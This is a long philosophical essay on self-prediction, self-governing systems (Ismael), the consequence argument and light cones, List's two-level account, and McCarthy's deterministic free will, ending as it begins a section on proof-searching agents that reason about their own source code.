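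Once she settles at even odds between leaving the city and staying, the calculation favours neither, but she still has to do one or the other. It also puts her chance of survival at one half in either city, although she knows that only one in ten people survives in the city they choose.

Levi would not begin this calculation. If she cannot assign a probability to going to Aleppo, then by the formula for P(A) she cannot assign one to Death's being there, and she cannot work out U. Levi compares options by the probability of each outcome given the option. Her chance of survival is one in ten given either city, so the two are equally good and she has no reason to waver.

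The two methods lead to different choices if the journey is tiring enough to lower the value of going to Aleppo by, say, 0.16. On Levi's method, Damascus is then better. On the causal method, Aleppo is worth 0.74 − 0.8q and Damascus 0.1 + 0.8q, which are equal when q is 0.4. A woman who revises her forecast in small steps ends up 40 per cent likely to make a journey that Levi would tell her not to make. Levi regards this as a fault in causal decision theory. He says that if deliberation crowds out prediction, then Newcomb's problem, a better-known puzzle about a reliable predictor, is not a proper decision problem.

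But it can be hard to avoid assigning a probability to one's own act. Suppose the records show that, for each city, nine in ten of the people who go there find Death there, and nine in ten of the people Death waits for there go there. Let q be the probability that she goes to Aleppo and d the probability that Death is there. Then d = 0.1 + 0.8q and q = 0.1 + 0.8d, and the only solution is q = d = 0.5. If she applies both records to herself, she has given her own act a probability of one half, even if she didn't mean to. Rabinowicz makes the general point that evidence running in both directions can determine such a probability. A defender of the strong thesis has to say that the agent may use the first record while she deliberates, but not the second.

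### Using one's own record

Nobody in the main dispute objects to people planning around what they will do later. Rabinowicz describes a game in which a player can stop at once, which gives him and his partner 9 each. If both go on, the player makes one last move, which gives them 10 each if he plays it correctly and nothing if he does not. If he can rely on his partner but knows that he gets such moves right only 80 per cent of the time, going on has an expected value of 8 for him, so he should stop and take the 9. He could not compare the two options if he could not forecast his own later move.

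The case of the woman with the diary is less settled, because she wants to forecast the choice she is making tonight. Levi counts an act as an option only if the agent is certain that she will perform it if she chooses it. Her diary shows that she often fails to exercise after deciding to, so strictly speaking she is choosing tonight between two resolutions. She can compare them using only the diary's two forecasts, a 60 per cent chance of exercising after one and a 5 per cent chance after the other.

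But suppose a friend who might join her asks, before she has decided, how likely she is to exercise tomorrow. On Rabinowicz's and Hájek's view, she can combine the 70 per cent chance of deciding to exercise with the other two figures and answer 43.5 per cent. On Levi's view, she has no answer until she has decided, although her friend could work one out from the diary. This is awkward for Levi's view, because she can give her friend the figure and then go on thinking about whether to exercise.

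Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to her are so closely tied to their causes that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. On this view, the diary does not bind her. This is right about her decision, because once she has decided to exercise, it no longer matters that she decides to on only seven evenings in ten. But the 60 per cent figure already describes mornings that followed such a decision, so deciding again is no evidence against it.

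Rabinowicz suggests that a forecast can also save effort, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that one is unlikely to choose anyway. This is sensible for minor choices, such as what to have for breakfast, but riskier for a smoker who never seriously considers giving up because he never has before. His forecast that he will go on smoking is accurate partly because he uses it as a reason not to consider giving up. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) allows such forecasts only under a condition like the one Hieronymi sets for people who plan around their own weakness. Under that condition, the smoker still has to consider giving up, however unlikely his record makes it.

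## Ismael's account of self-governing physical systems

A contrary box falsifies every prediction it receives, and a faulty screen that always shows "tea" can never display a wrong prediction of what it will show next, but neither decides anything. Limits on prediction therefore cannot explain what a decision is, or how a decision can control an act if earlier events determined the decision itself. Ismael addresses both questions in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* by combining a description of self-governing systems with a theory of causation.

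### Order without a centre

Termites build elaborate structures, organise foraging expeditions and store food for the winter, though none of them has a plan for the colony. Each termite responds in a fixed way to its immediate surroundings, unaware of what most of the others are doing. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, Ismael (2010) calls such a system self-organizing. Its order arises from parts that each follow their own rules, and nothing in it gathers information or directs the work.

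If someone cuts a hydra, a small freshwater animal, in half, the top half grows a new tail and the bottom half grows a new head. This happens because chemicals spread through the animal's body in different concentrations, and the concentration at each point switches genes on or off in the cells there. Each cell therefore responds to the state of the whole animal, although no part of the animal represents that state.

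The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares human intelligence to termite colonies and to chess-playing programs. He holds that no sharp line separates systems that really deliberate from systems that people merely find it useful to describe as deliberating. Ismael agrees that self-organization should be the default explanation of behaviour that looks coordinated, but she thinks there is such a line.

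### A ship that steers by a map

In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael defines self-governing systems as "complex systems whose global behaviour is guided by a subsystem" (quoted in Deng and Landsman's review, *Does physics make us free?*). Her main comparison is with a corporation. According to Hoefer's (2016) review, also titled *How Physics Makes Us Free*, the self resembles an executive committee that has good but incomplete information about the company and its surroundings, weighs everything up and sends its decisions to the departments.

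The example in her 2010 paper, a ship that navigates by a map, shows the workings more clearly. "The ship" here includes the crew and instruments. Nobody on board needs a plan of the whole. Each crew member follows a simple script, and even the officers only partly understand their tools. The information comes together on the map, in a repeating series of steps:

1. **Sensing.** The crew take sightings and read the instruments.
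2. **Self-location.** They plot the ship's position on the map, which also holds information about places they cannot currently see.
3. **Comparing options.** The officers compare the position with the destination, which they may reconsider in the light of the new information, and work out ways of getting there.
4. **Deciding.** They settle on a direction.
5. **Acting.** They issue orders, and the crew set the sails and the rudder.
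6. **Revising the self-model.** The ship moves, so the next readings are different, partly because of the last orders. The crew correct the position on the map and begin again.

Ismael calls this the self-representational loop. It is a loop because the effects of the ship's own orders come back to it as new information. The steps need not be separate. If m is the state of the map and s the state of the ship, one can also describe them as changing together continuously:

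dm/dt = F(m, s)  and  ds/dt = G(s, m).

Each rate of change depends on both states, as with two pendulums on the same wall that disturb each other through its vibrations.

The map could be a sheet of paper, a computer database or something spread across the whole system. Ismael's account therefore doesn't require a central place in the brain where the map is kept and used, and neuroscientists have found none. Not everything passes through the loop. A person's heartbeat and immune system work without it, and reflexes are often faster than the loop.

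The extra computation makes the system more flexible. Ismael describes a system's behaviour at a given moment by its response function, which pairs each stimulus with a response. A termite's response function is more or less fixed. An animal that learns by conditioning can change its own, but only slowly, after repeated exposure. Conditioning can therefore keep up with features of the world that change slowly, but not with a moving creature's location. The ship's response depends on its position on the map and its destination as well as the stimulus. In the same west wind, the crew set the sails one way for a harbour to the north and another way for one to the south, and they can switch as soon as the officers choose a different harbour. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans 2024), a thesis that builds on the book, describes this as decoupling behaviour from the environment.

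The loop also gives other people a single place to influence the system. You can get someone to pack a suitcase by asking her, and she will coordinate her own arms and legs. You can't address an ant colony this way. A revealed prediction reaches a person by the same route as a request. When the woman at breakfast reads "porridge" on her slip, the prediction becomes part of the model that guides her actions, and her response depends on the rest of that model. In the contrary box, the input controls the lamps directly, without passing through such a model.

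### Causes and outside interventions

The loop is a physical process, so in a deterministic world earlier states fix every step of it. Many people conclude that the past compels the decision. In *Freedom Compulsion and Causation* (2007), Ismael follows David Hume in arguing that people get the idea of compulsion from experience and wrongly project it onto regularities in nature. She replaces it with the interventionist account of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Clark Glymour and James Woodward developed. On this account, X causes Y if an outside intervention that changed X, disconnecting it from whatever normally determines it, would thereby change Y.

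For example, people whose breath smells of cigarettes are more likely to get cancer, but giving them mints would not lower the cancer rate, while getting them to stop smoking would. Ismael's *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* gives a second example, a news broadcast in which a forecaster announces rain and President Obama announces new measures in Afghanistan. Both announcements are good evidence of what will happen, but firing the president would stop the measures, while firing the forecaster would not stop the rain.

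The laws that connect earlier and later states may not be enough to settle whether a decision is like the president's announcement or like the forecaster's. Suppose the woman eats prunes if her doctor has advised them and porridge if not, and she always decides on the dish she eats. Let P be 1 if the doctor has advised prunes and 0 if not. Let D be her decision and A what she eats, with 1 for prunes and 0 for porridge. Then P = D = A every morning, but two different mechanisms would produce this pattern.

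| | The advice works through the decision | The advice works round the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | D = P and A = D | D = P and A = P |
| The doctor advises prunes and nobody interferes | She decides on prunes and eats prunes | She decides on prunes and eats prunes |
| The doctor advises prunes, but an outside hand changes her decision to porridge | She eats porridge | She eats prunes |

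In the right-hand column, the advice produces her decision, but the decision has no effect of its own. The two mechanisms differ only in the last row, which describes something that never happens unless somebody interferes. Ismael points out that almost any set of equations for a whole system with two or more variables is compatible with several conflicting causal structures.

### Why the account fits parts better than the whole

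Intervening on a system requires something outside it. Ismael imagines an apprentice mechanic who wants to understand a car engine. He needs more than a formula that gives the state of the whole engine at one time from its state at another. He also has to learn what the piston, the valves and the camshaft each do when their input varies freely. He cannot learn this from the assembled engine alone, because its parts restrict one another's movement. If the engine were the entire universe, nobody would be there to turn the crankshaft or to want to know what would happen if someone did. Pernu (2017), in *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, quotes Pearl's remark that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

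Ismael emphasizes, however, that determinism connects only complete states of the universe. Pernu infers that the initial state of the universe is a sufficient condition of everything people do but not a cause of any particular act. A woman can greet a neighbour with many different words and movements, and most details of the universe's earlier state make no difference to whether she greets him. The cause is something that would have had to be different for her not to greet him, and that is more likely to be her recognising him than the initial state of the universe.

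Deng and Landsman object that it is unclear how interventionism relates to physics and free will, since researchers have mainly used its mathematics in machine learning, forensic statistics and the social sciences. They are at least partly right about physics. Interventionists define an intervention as a kind of causal process, as Ismael acknowledges, so their account cannot explain how causation arises from laws stated without causal terms. Its relevance to free will is clearer, because the table shows two women with the same history, only one of whom controls what she eats for breakfast by deciding.

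### The route through the decision

Ismael calls this "pivotal control". In a passage Pernu quotes from the book, a person has it over a kind of behaviour "just in case decision plays a pivotal role in its production". The ship has something similar. Changing the destination while leaving the weather and the hull as they were would send the ship somewhere else. Changing yesterday's weather while leaving the map, the destination and the ship's present condition as they are would not change today's orders. The past affects the ship's course through what it has left on the map and in the ship.

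By this test, Coghill controls his breakfast but not a sneeze already under way, because intervening from outside to change his decision would change only the breakfast. Ismael thus precisely defines the difference that MacKay's test missed.

Ismael also explains how the same decision can be both free to vary and determined. An engineer can model a piston alone, with an input that varies freely, or as part of an engine that fixes its input, and the two models do not conflict. In the same way, the woman treats her choice as a free variable while she is deciding, because she wants to know what each option would lead to. A psychologist may treat the same choice as an effect of her upbringing, and so may the woman when she wants to understand herself. For Ismael, which model to use is a practical question, and the larger one does not take precedence over the smaller.

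### How a person makes a self

A person's model of herself contains much more than a ship's map, which needs to show only where the ship is. Ismael thinks that building this model brings the self into existence. In Deng and Landsman's summary, the person learns to separate what objects are like from where she stands in relation to them, and what she does from what happens to her. She also realises that she is an object that other people perceive, and comes to see herself as someone with a history and values.

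Eventually people make their own thoughts part of the model. Someone who writes down what she thinks can check whether it is consistent and ask whether it is correct, so she can revise the goals and standards she decides by as well as her picture of the world. Suppose the woman who has voted yes in every referendum for thirty years began because her parents did. At forty she studies the case for voting no, finds it weak, and from then on votes yes for her own reasons. Her parents are still among the causes of her next vote, but their influence now passes through the judgment she made at forty. *The big question of 'how physics makes us free'* (2016), a University of Arizona press release about the book, describes every decision as drawing on the unique set of beliefs, memories and goals a person has built up over a lifetime.

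Deng and Landsman question this account, pointing out that a point of view normally belongs to someone, so explaining how one arises does not yet explain who occupies it. Ismael's 2010 paper denies that the occupant is a special object inside the system that looks out through its eyes. That is a good answer to the question of what steers the body, since the loop does, but it does not explain why there is any experience of steering. Hoefer notes that a corporation is not conscious, and that Ismael regards the role of consciousness in decisions as unclear.

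The reviewers also complain that the book assumes the comparison with a corporation without arguing for it, and that it contains no cognitive neuroscience. Evans tries to supply some of the missing detail from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives and acts by reducing errors in its own predictions. Evans thinks people are most fully free when they deliberately change their own cognitive processes.

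### A decision with causes of its own

Pernu's main objection is that Ismael has answered the wrong question. He accepts that decisions may be "pivotal difference-makers" for acts, so that removing one would make the world run differently. But one could say the same of a cog in a clock, even though its every movement depends on the other cogs. Opponents of compatibilism don't dispute that people act on their decisions, but they deny that people are free to make those decisions if factors beyond their control determine them. Pernu says that to answer this, one would have to show that no earlier event makes the difference to what a person decides.

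Interventionism cannot show that. In both columns of the table, an intervention that changed the doctor's advice would change the woman's decision, so the advice is a cause of the decision by the same test that makes the decision a cause of the meal. Ismael would agree, since she allows for models in which family and culture influence what people choose. But she denies that these causes compel the decision or prevent it from having any effect. Her argument succeeds against the fear that the past bypasses the decision. But calling the choice between models practical does not remove Pernu's worry, because whichever model anyone finds useful, only one decision in the larger model is compatible with the actual past.

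The philosopher Galen Strawson made a similar complaint about Dennett's theory of freedom, that it does not give people the "ultimate, buck-stopping responsibility" they are sure they have. Ismael replies that if science has no room for such responsibility, we should reject the intuition that we have it, and she compares this intuition to the ideas about space and time that general relativity overturned. The comparison is not very convincing, because physicists could test relativity's predictions, but no measurement could show what responsibility requires.

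Ismael could give a better reply by using an argument Strawson makes elsewhere. To be ultimately responsible for a decision, the voter would have to be responsible for the standards she used in making it. She would then have to have chosen those standards by earlier standards for which she was also responsible, and so on, back to a time before she could choose anything. Chance events in her brain would not help her complete this series. Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not the world is deterministic. The lack of ultimate responsibility is therefore not a problem specific to deterministic physics. Ismael's account of the self leaves the voter with a smaller kind of authorship, in which she revises some of what she started with using the rest.

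### Manipulated agents

Someone else might control a person whose loop works perfectly. The philosopher Derk Pereboom tells four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills someone for personal gain. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his reasoning directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to do so as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every version Plum weighs his reasons and acts on them. Pereboom argues that no version differs from the next in a way that matters to responsibility, so if the manipulated Plum is not to blame, neither is the ordinary one.

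Hoefer is pleased that Ismael's book leaves out the evil neurosurgeon common in the literature on free will, but Ismael's theory still applies to such cases. Suppose that the neuroscientists watch Plum continuously and correct him whenever he departs from their plan. Changing his goals would then make no difference to what he does, so the causal route to the killing bypasses his decision. Ismael also requires a system's guiding model to be in constant two-way contact with the parts it steers. The scientists' plan meets that requirement, so the self-governing system is Plum and the scientists together.

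If they only programmed Plum at birth, however, he governs himself by Ismael's criteria, because they no longer have any part in the process and a change in his goals would change what he does. How far he has also made himself depends on whether he can question the selfishness he started with. If the programme prevents this, he lacks an ability that the voter had at forty, though a harsh enough upbringing could take it away too. The woman with an implanted craving for porridge passed MacKay's test, but how far she has made herself likewise depends on whether she can find out about the craving and decide what to do about it.

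This view rejects Pereboom's assumption that neighbouring cases must receive the same verdict, because self-government and self-making come in degrees. Some people will still feel that it matters whether another person designed Plum's character for a purpose, and nothing in the loop depends on this. But Ismael says that holding people responsible needs a separate argument, so the cases count against her account only if one also claims that a working loop is enough for blame.

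### Thermostats, missiles and chess programs

A thermostat also acts on what it measures and then measures the result. It turns on the heating, the room warms up, and the higher reading turns the heating off. But it is not self-governing, because it stores no model that includes itself, compares no options, and always responds to the same temperature in the same way. A thermostat that adjusts its schedule over several weeks is not self-governing either. It is what Ismael calls an adaptive system, whose response function changes only through conditioning.

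A missile that navigates by GPS, however, does qualify as self-governing, and Ismael lists it among her examples. A chess program arguably qualifies too, since it represents the board and its own side, compares the consequences of possible moves, makes one, and updates the position after its opponent replies. Ismael thinks that talk of goals and reasoning can be literally true of self-governing systems but not of termite colonies, and that Dennett's chess player fits this view much better than his termites do.

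The missile fits awkwardly with her definition, which requires self-governing systems to form goals, because somebody else chose its target. If intermediate goals are enough, such as the next turn, the missile meets the definition but decides only how to reach the target. If the system must also form its final goals, the missile should not be on the list. Either way, the missile cannot do what the voter did at forty, because nothing it learns on the way can lead it to reconsider its purpose. Ismael calls self-governance "at best a precursor" to the kind of mind that people have, so she can count missiles as self-governing without attributing free will to them.

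It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone which systems are self-governing. Ismael considers a test based on Herbert Simon's observation that the complexity of an ant's winding path comes from the ground rather than the ant. On this test, a self-governing system's responses should be more complex than the stimuli that prompt them. But she concedes that nobody has a neutral way to measure the complexity of a stimulus, and that a system behaving partly at random would also pass. One has to examine how the system produces its responses, which is easier with a chess program, whose source code one can read, than with a person.

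## What the past and the laws fix before a choice is made

Pernu's worry about Ismael's account was that only one decision is compatible with the actual past. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen used the same thought in 1975 to build what philosophers call the consequence argument. In his 1983 summary, which Evans quotes, van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws, so the consequences of these things, including our present acts, are not up to us.

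### The consequence argument step by step

Suppose the woman who has voted yes for thirty years is about to do so again. Let P be a complete description of the world on some day before she was born, L a statement of the laws, and V the statement that she votes yes. N(X) means "X is true, and nobody has ever had any choice about it". As before, □ means "necessarily" and ⊃ means "if … then". One version of van Inwagen's proof goes like this:

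1. □((P and L) ⊃ V). This is determinism.
2. □(P ⊃ (L ⊃ V)). This is step 1 in another form.
3. N(P ⊃ (L ⊃ V)). Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
4. N(P). Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L ⊃ V), from steps 3 and 4.
6. N(L). Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N(V), from steps 5 and 6.

Steps 5 and 7 rely on the rule that if nobody has a choice about X, and nobody has a choice about whether X ⊃ Y, then nobody has a choice about Y. The conclusion is only that she has no choice about her vote, not that her vote is necessary, so the proof avoids the fallacy that Coghill found in MacKay's use of "inevitable".

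Some compatibilists dispute the part about the laws. David Lewis argued in 1981 that the voter is able to vote no, and that if she had, events shortly beforehand would have departed slightly from the actual laws. This ability, he said, does not require the incredible power to break a law by her own act. Ismael also doubts this part, since her 2016 book treats the laws as patterns that people's acts contribute to, not as "iron rails".

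Her reply from physics concerns P instead. In *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, Ismael (2023) says that a simple version of the argument bothered her more than any other. People think of the past as fixed and the future as open, but determinism seems to make the future as fixed as the past. If facts in place long before her birth settle everything she does, refining the definition of freedom doesn't seem to help. She therefore asks whether determinism implies that there are such facts.

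### A list of events and the fact that there is nothing else

Ismael argues that a list of everything that happens in a Newtonian world up to the moment when the woman picks up her pencil does not entail that she marks "yes" a fraction of a second later. The laws also allow a world in which everything on the list happens, but something not on the list knocks the pencil from her hand.

The addition must leave the listed events unchanged. An imaginary pellet that affects things only on contact would work, and since Newtonian mechanics sets no limit to its speed, it can start from any distance away. A star would not work, because its gravity would have affected those events all along.

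The list entails her vote only if we add that there is nothing else. Philosophers call this a totality fact. The total state of the world is everything there is at one time, together with this fact. No collection of events implies it, just as a list of the people in a room does not imply that nobody else is there. A person could keep adding facts to the list forever without being entitled to conclude that it was complete.

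This is correct, but it barely weakens the consequence argument. P was a complete description, so it already includes the totality fact, and nobody now has a choice about whether the world contained anything more on a day before the woman was born. Ismael herself calls the Newtonian case "somewhat equivocal". In the *Author Response to Commentaries* she grants that in a deterministic Newtonian world a fixed past entails a fixed future, which can be open only in the sense that people do not know it. Her reply therefore depends on relativity.

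### Light cones

In relativity nothing travels faster than light. When the woman picks up her pencil, the past light cone of that event contains every event from which light, or anything slower, could have reached her by then. Its future light cone contains every event that light or a slower signal leaving her at that moment could reach. All other events are in what Ismael calls the absolute elsewhere. They cannot have affected her yet, and her picking up the pencil cannot affect them.

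An event that happened t seconds ago and r kilometres away is in her past light cone if r is at most 300,000 × t. The word "cone" comes from a diagram in which time runs up the page and space is a flat sheet. A flash of light spreads out in a growing circle, and the circles at successive times form a cone.

Sunlight takes about 8.3 minutes to reach her, so a solar flare that happened ten minutes ago is in her past light cone, while one that happened three minutes ago is in the elsewhere. Under relativity, there is also no objective answer to whether the later flare happened before she picked up the pencil. It did by her own clock, but for someone passing her at 40 per cent of the speed of light, heading away from the Sun, it has not happened yet. All observers agree, however, that the flare happens before its light reaches the polling station.

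### What is missing one second before the vote

Suppose she will mark the ballot in one second. The mark has a larger past light cone than the present moment. T seconds ago, the present moment's cone included everything within 300,000 × T kilometres of her, and the mark's cone included everything within 300,000 × (T + 1) kilometres. The difference is a shell 300,000 kilometres thick, and no signal sent from it at that time has reached her yet.

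A year ago this shell was a light-year away in every direction. Now it is a ball around her that does not reach the Moon. If she will not decide for another ten minutes, the shell is 180 million kilometres thick, and the present ball includes the Sun.

The laws entail the mark only when combined with data about a whole cross-section of its past light cone, including the shell outside the agent's own past light cone. So even if the agent knew every microscopic detail of her own past light cone, Ismael argues, the laws would still allow indefinitely many futures. In one of them, a burst of radiation that is now just outside that cone kills her within half a second. A description of the shell would supply the missing data, and so would an equivalent description of everything that will reach her from outside during the second before the mark.

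General relativity complicates this because it allows space to be curved. In a small enough closed universe, light from every region might already have reached her, and the shell would be empty. Ismael answers with a theorem that the philosopher John Manchak published in 2009. It shows that, with rare exceptions, whatever has reached an observer is also compatible with a universe that has a different overall shape, so her past would still not entail her future. But this brings back the Newtonian point in another form. The fact missing from her past is that the universe contains nothing more, and nobody has a choice about that either.

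### Three kinds of determinism

Ismael uses these results to distinguish three claims that people often confuse. She assesses each claim for Newtonian mechanics and for electromagnetism in special relativity.

| Claim | What it means | Ismael's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Local microdeterminism | The state of any open system, with the influences that reach it from outside, fixes what it does next | True |
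| Laplacean determinism | The state of the universe along any complete slice across space fixes its whole future | True |
| Causal determinism | Earlier events necessitate every event | False |

Local microdeterminism implies Laplacean determinism. If s₀ is a system's state now, e is everything that reaches it from outside, and s₁ is its later state, then local microdeterminism says that

s₁ = F(s₀, e).

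The universe has no outside, so e drops out and s₁ depends on s₀ alone. Ismael compares this determinism to the conservation of energy. If no exchange between neighbouring things creates or destroys energy, the total stays the same, even though nothing keeps track of it. Likewise, the whole can be deterministic even if nothing fixed its total state in advance.

Under this definition, I think Ismael is wrong to reject causal determinism. Every event in a cross-section of the mark's past light cone happens before the mark, for every observer, and together these events necessitate it. Ismael writes that the events in the shell do not objectively happen before the later event, but they lack an objective order relative to the present moment, when the woman picks up the pencil, not relative to the mark. She can make only the narrower claim, which she makes elsewhere, that no moment before the mark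 has all of these events in its past.

### Information from the future

Ismael uses "information *about* the future" for what someone derives from the past using laws, as Clairaut did for the comet. Information *from* the future cannot be derived this way, and she compares it to the contents of a crystal ball.

Ismael classes information about the total state with what a crystal ball would show. The woman cannot work out what is in the shell from anything in her past, and she can first learn of it when its signals reach her. If she knew the total state today, she would have information that can otherwise reach her only later, some of it much later. If someone could give such information to a contrary box, it would be like sending the box a message from its own future. On Ismael's view, this is why no predictor inside the world can have the knowledge that Laplace's intelligence had.

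The phrase makes the situation sound stranger than it is. A space probe close to the Sun may have recorded the three-minute-old flare without any foresight, because the flare is in the probe's past even though it is in the woman's future. Ismael rejects the idea that the flare is out there already and the woman merely does not know about it, because "already" means "in the past", and in relativity the past is always the past of some particular place and time.

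### How little comes out of the shell

Hardly anything that matters to a vote comes from the shell. A bus that will pass the polling station in a second is now a few metres down the road, and its position a ten-millionth of a second ago is in the woman's past light cone. The same is true of the clerk who is about to speak to her, and of anything else that moves much slower than light and has existed for more than a moment. Her past leaves out only what arrives at or near the speed of light, such as starlight, radio waves and some cosmic rays, and any changes these have just made to the things around her.

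Most of what has yet to reach the agent from outside its current past light cone is easy to forecast. The sunlight that comes through the window in the next second will be almost exactly like the sunlight in the last. Occasionally something unforeseeable may arrive, such as the light of an exploding star. But for nearly every choice, a predictor who knew the agent's past light cone and assumed that nothing extraordinary was on its way would be right.

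If a disturbance in an agent's brain doubled every hundredth of a second, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ in one second, and even a little starlight might be enough to tip her decision. Whether brains ever amplify disturbances like this is a question for neuroscience. If they do, it will matter most when she is so evenly balanced between options that almost anything could tip her. In that case, the starlight rather than her reasons would make the difference. Fink raised the same objection to chance events in the brain. Starlight would not change a firm choice, such as Coghill's to leave the beans off his breakfast.

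Ismael could say that she never claimed the distant influences were large. Her point is about entailment, which fails if the laws allow a single exception, however unlikely, such as the deadly burst of radiation. That is true, but the futures this leaves open differ in what happens to the woman. Local microdeterminism rules out two futures in which exactly the same things reach her but she votes differently.

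### Whether the consequence argument survives

Ismael anticipates this objection and presents it as a new argument about control: an agent's past light cone and everything that will reach her from outside together fix her future. She controls neither, so she does not control her future.

Ismael answers that the state of the agent's brain matters too, and repeats that the act comes about through the decision. She expects the objector to ask next what produced that brain state. She says this is a question for philosophy, not physics, and calls her paper "a ground-clearing exercise".

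Ismael has not disposed of the consequence argument as fully as she suggests, because a small repair restores it. Suppose we take a slice across the whole universe on some day before the woman was born, by the clocks in her home town. Some events on the slice are not objectively earlier than her birth, because they are too far away for light from them to have reached it. But nothing she ever does can affect any event on the slice, because the influence would have to outrun light or travel back in time. Laplacean determinism, which Ismael accepts, implies that the state along this slice and the laws entail her vote. So if we replace "what went on before we were born" with "what nothing we do can affect", the argument's seven steps still hold.

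Ismael might reply that events in the elsewhere are no more fixed than events in the future. But she explains "fixed" in two ways, as lying in the causal past and as being impervious to action, and events in the elsewhere are fixed only in the second sense. The flare of three minutes ago is not in the woman's causal past, but she can do nothing to alter it, and van Inwagen's argument requires only that.

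She also responds to a version by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, who holds that someone has the power to do a thing at a time t only if there is a possible world, with the same laws and the same past up to t, in which that person does it at t. Ismael thinks the voter passes this test, because the voter's past light cone when facing the choice is compatible with many different acts. But the voter faces the choice before t, and the past light cone of the act itself is compatible with only one act.

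Ismael concedes much of this in her latest statements. The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Miller objected that relativity is not enough for human freedom, and she agrees in the *Author Response to Commentaries*. She says she meant the point about relativity only as an answer to people who think that the past has already fixed the future and that we merely don't know how. She accepts that data along a complete slice entail her acts, "when all is said and done", and insists only that no such slice lies within her past when she acts.

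The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who broadly agrees with Ismael, brought up data that people can gather only much later. Ismael imagines looking back, at the moment of her death, at a cross-section of her past light cone from long before her conception. Those data would fix everything she had ever done. She admits that this seems upsetting, but says it would undermine the openness she had while deciding only if the events had "already" been on their way to her, an idea that has no legitimate meaning in relativity. The repaired argument does not use the word "already" and relies only on the claims that the events settle what she does and that she could never have affected them.

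Ismael's physics does count against embedded predictability. Nobody standing next to the voter, even someone who knew everything that had reached them both, could have deduced her vote with complete certainty. Ismael and Rovelli also share another idea of an open future, which does not depend on light cones. Rovelli's example is a deterministic computer that plays chess. Before it moves, it works through many ways the game might continue, and which of them happens depends partly on this process. Rovelli says that the future is open for the computer in a very literal sense. The same would be true of a chess computer in Newton's world, where P and L entail every move.

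### Christian List's two levels

In his 2019 book *Why Free Will Is Real*, Christian List argues that physics may be deterministic while the same world, described in terms of people and their choices, is not. On his view, agents can therefore have alternatives. Coghill describes this position as an attempt to combine compatibilism with libertarianism, the view that a free agent must have more than one real possibility.

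A toy world with four physical states shows how this can be so.

| Physical state before | The voter, described as an agent | Physical state after | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Undecided | c | Votes yes |
| b | Undecided | d | Votes no |

Each physical state leads to exactly one other, so the physics is deterministic. But "undecided" covers both physical states a and b, and in this world an undecided voter may go on to vote either way. List holds that beliefs, aims and options, rather than particles, explain what people do, so what an agent can do depends on which histories are possible at the level of agents. He argues that the consequence argument confuses the two levels, because P and L belong to physics, while only a description of agents can mention having a choice.

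Coghill finds a conflict with another part of List's view, that the level of agents supervenes on the physical level, so nothing about the agent can differ without some physical difference. He again objects that the voter is in only one of the physical states, and that this state determines her vote.

List can answer that fixing the exact physical state is the confusion he objects to. We say that a tossed coin can land either way, even though the flick of the thumb had some exact speed. But the coin then has alternatives in the same sense as the voter, so they cannot be what makes her free. List also requires that an agent's intentions control what she does, which no coin satisfies, but Ismael's pivotal control could meet that requirement in a world with no alternatives at either level.

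Coghill thinks List's scheme could work in theory if a looser relation replaced supervenience. It is hard to see how that would help with a vote. Marking yes and marking no involve different pencil movements, and the physical state fixes how the pencil moves, however loosely the voter's thoughts depend on that state.

Ismael and List both find several futures in a deterministic world by leaving something out of the description of the present. Ismael leaves out events that have not reached the agent. She stresses that her possibilities are not a product of coarse description, since they would remain if the agent knew every microscopic fact about her past. List's possibilities would not remain, because a and b differ inside the voter's head before she votes. His alternatives have the advantage of not depending on remote signals, and they could exist in a Newtonian world. But the voter has no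 choice about whether she is in a or b, or about what is in the shell, so a defender of van Inwagen can add either set of facts to P.

People who have made up their minds are also a problem for List's view. Suppose that every physical state in which the woman is convinced of the case for yes leads to a yes vote. Then she has only one possible future at the level of agents too, even though she became convinced by studying the arguments at forty and votes for her own reasons. List would have to say that she is not free to vote no, or find some rare brain state in which she is convinced but which still leads to a no vote.

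## Programs that prove theorems about their own source code

Christian List found two possible futures for the voter by leaving her exact physical state out of the description. A program can also leave information out when it lists its own options. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist McCarthy (2005) describes a deterministic decision-maker that first works out which acts are open to it and what each would lead to, using a theory that does not determine which act it will perform. It then uses a fixed rule to pick the act whose consequences it prefers.

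McCarthy's example is greedy John, who can do A₁ or A₂. A₁ would leave him with two million dollars, and A₂ with one million. These facts leave open which he will do. If we add that John prefers more money and does whatever leads to the situation he prefers, it follows that he will do A₁. An onlooker who has all these facts can therefore predict what John will do, while John compares his options using only the first set, which leaves his choice open. McCarthy thinks people feel free because they can observe themselves at the stage when they have listed their choices.

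On this account, free will depends on how a system works inside. One program for noughts and crosses might compare the consequences of its moves, while another looks up every position in a table. They could play identically, but only the first has free will in McCarthy's sense. He also proposes an experiment to find out whether apes have it. An ape moves a lever that sends a prize bouncing off six baffles to either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set in two ways, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that has practised on 32 of them gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it is probably following the prize's path in its head.

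McCarthy leaves praise and blame for a more elaborate theory, so he does not answer Pernu's worry that only one decision is compatible with the actual past. But his account raises the question of what happens to John's self-prediction if his own theory includes the rule by which he chooses.

John would know that he was going to do A₁ and still know that A₂ leads to one million dollars, because McCarthy's theory assigns a result to every act, including acts that never happen. McCarthy gives John these results. A program that has only its source code and a description of its surroundings must work them out, and it can get them wrong if it knows what it will do.

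### An agent that searches for proofs

Let A be the agent's program and U the program for its surroundings, which responds to A's output with a payoff. The agent has the source code of both, its own by Kleene's method. For each act a, it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

A = a ⊃ U = u,

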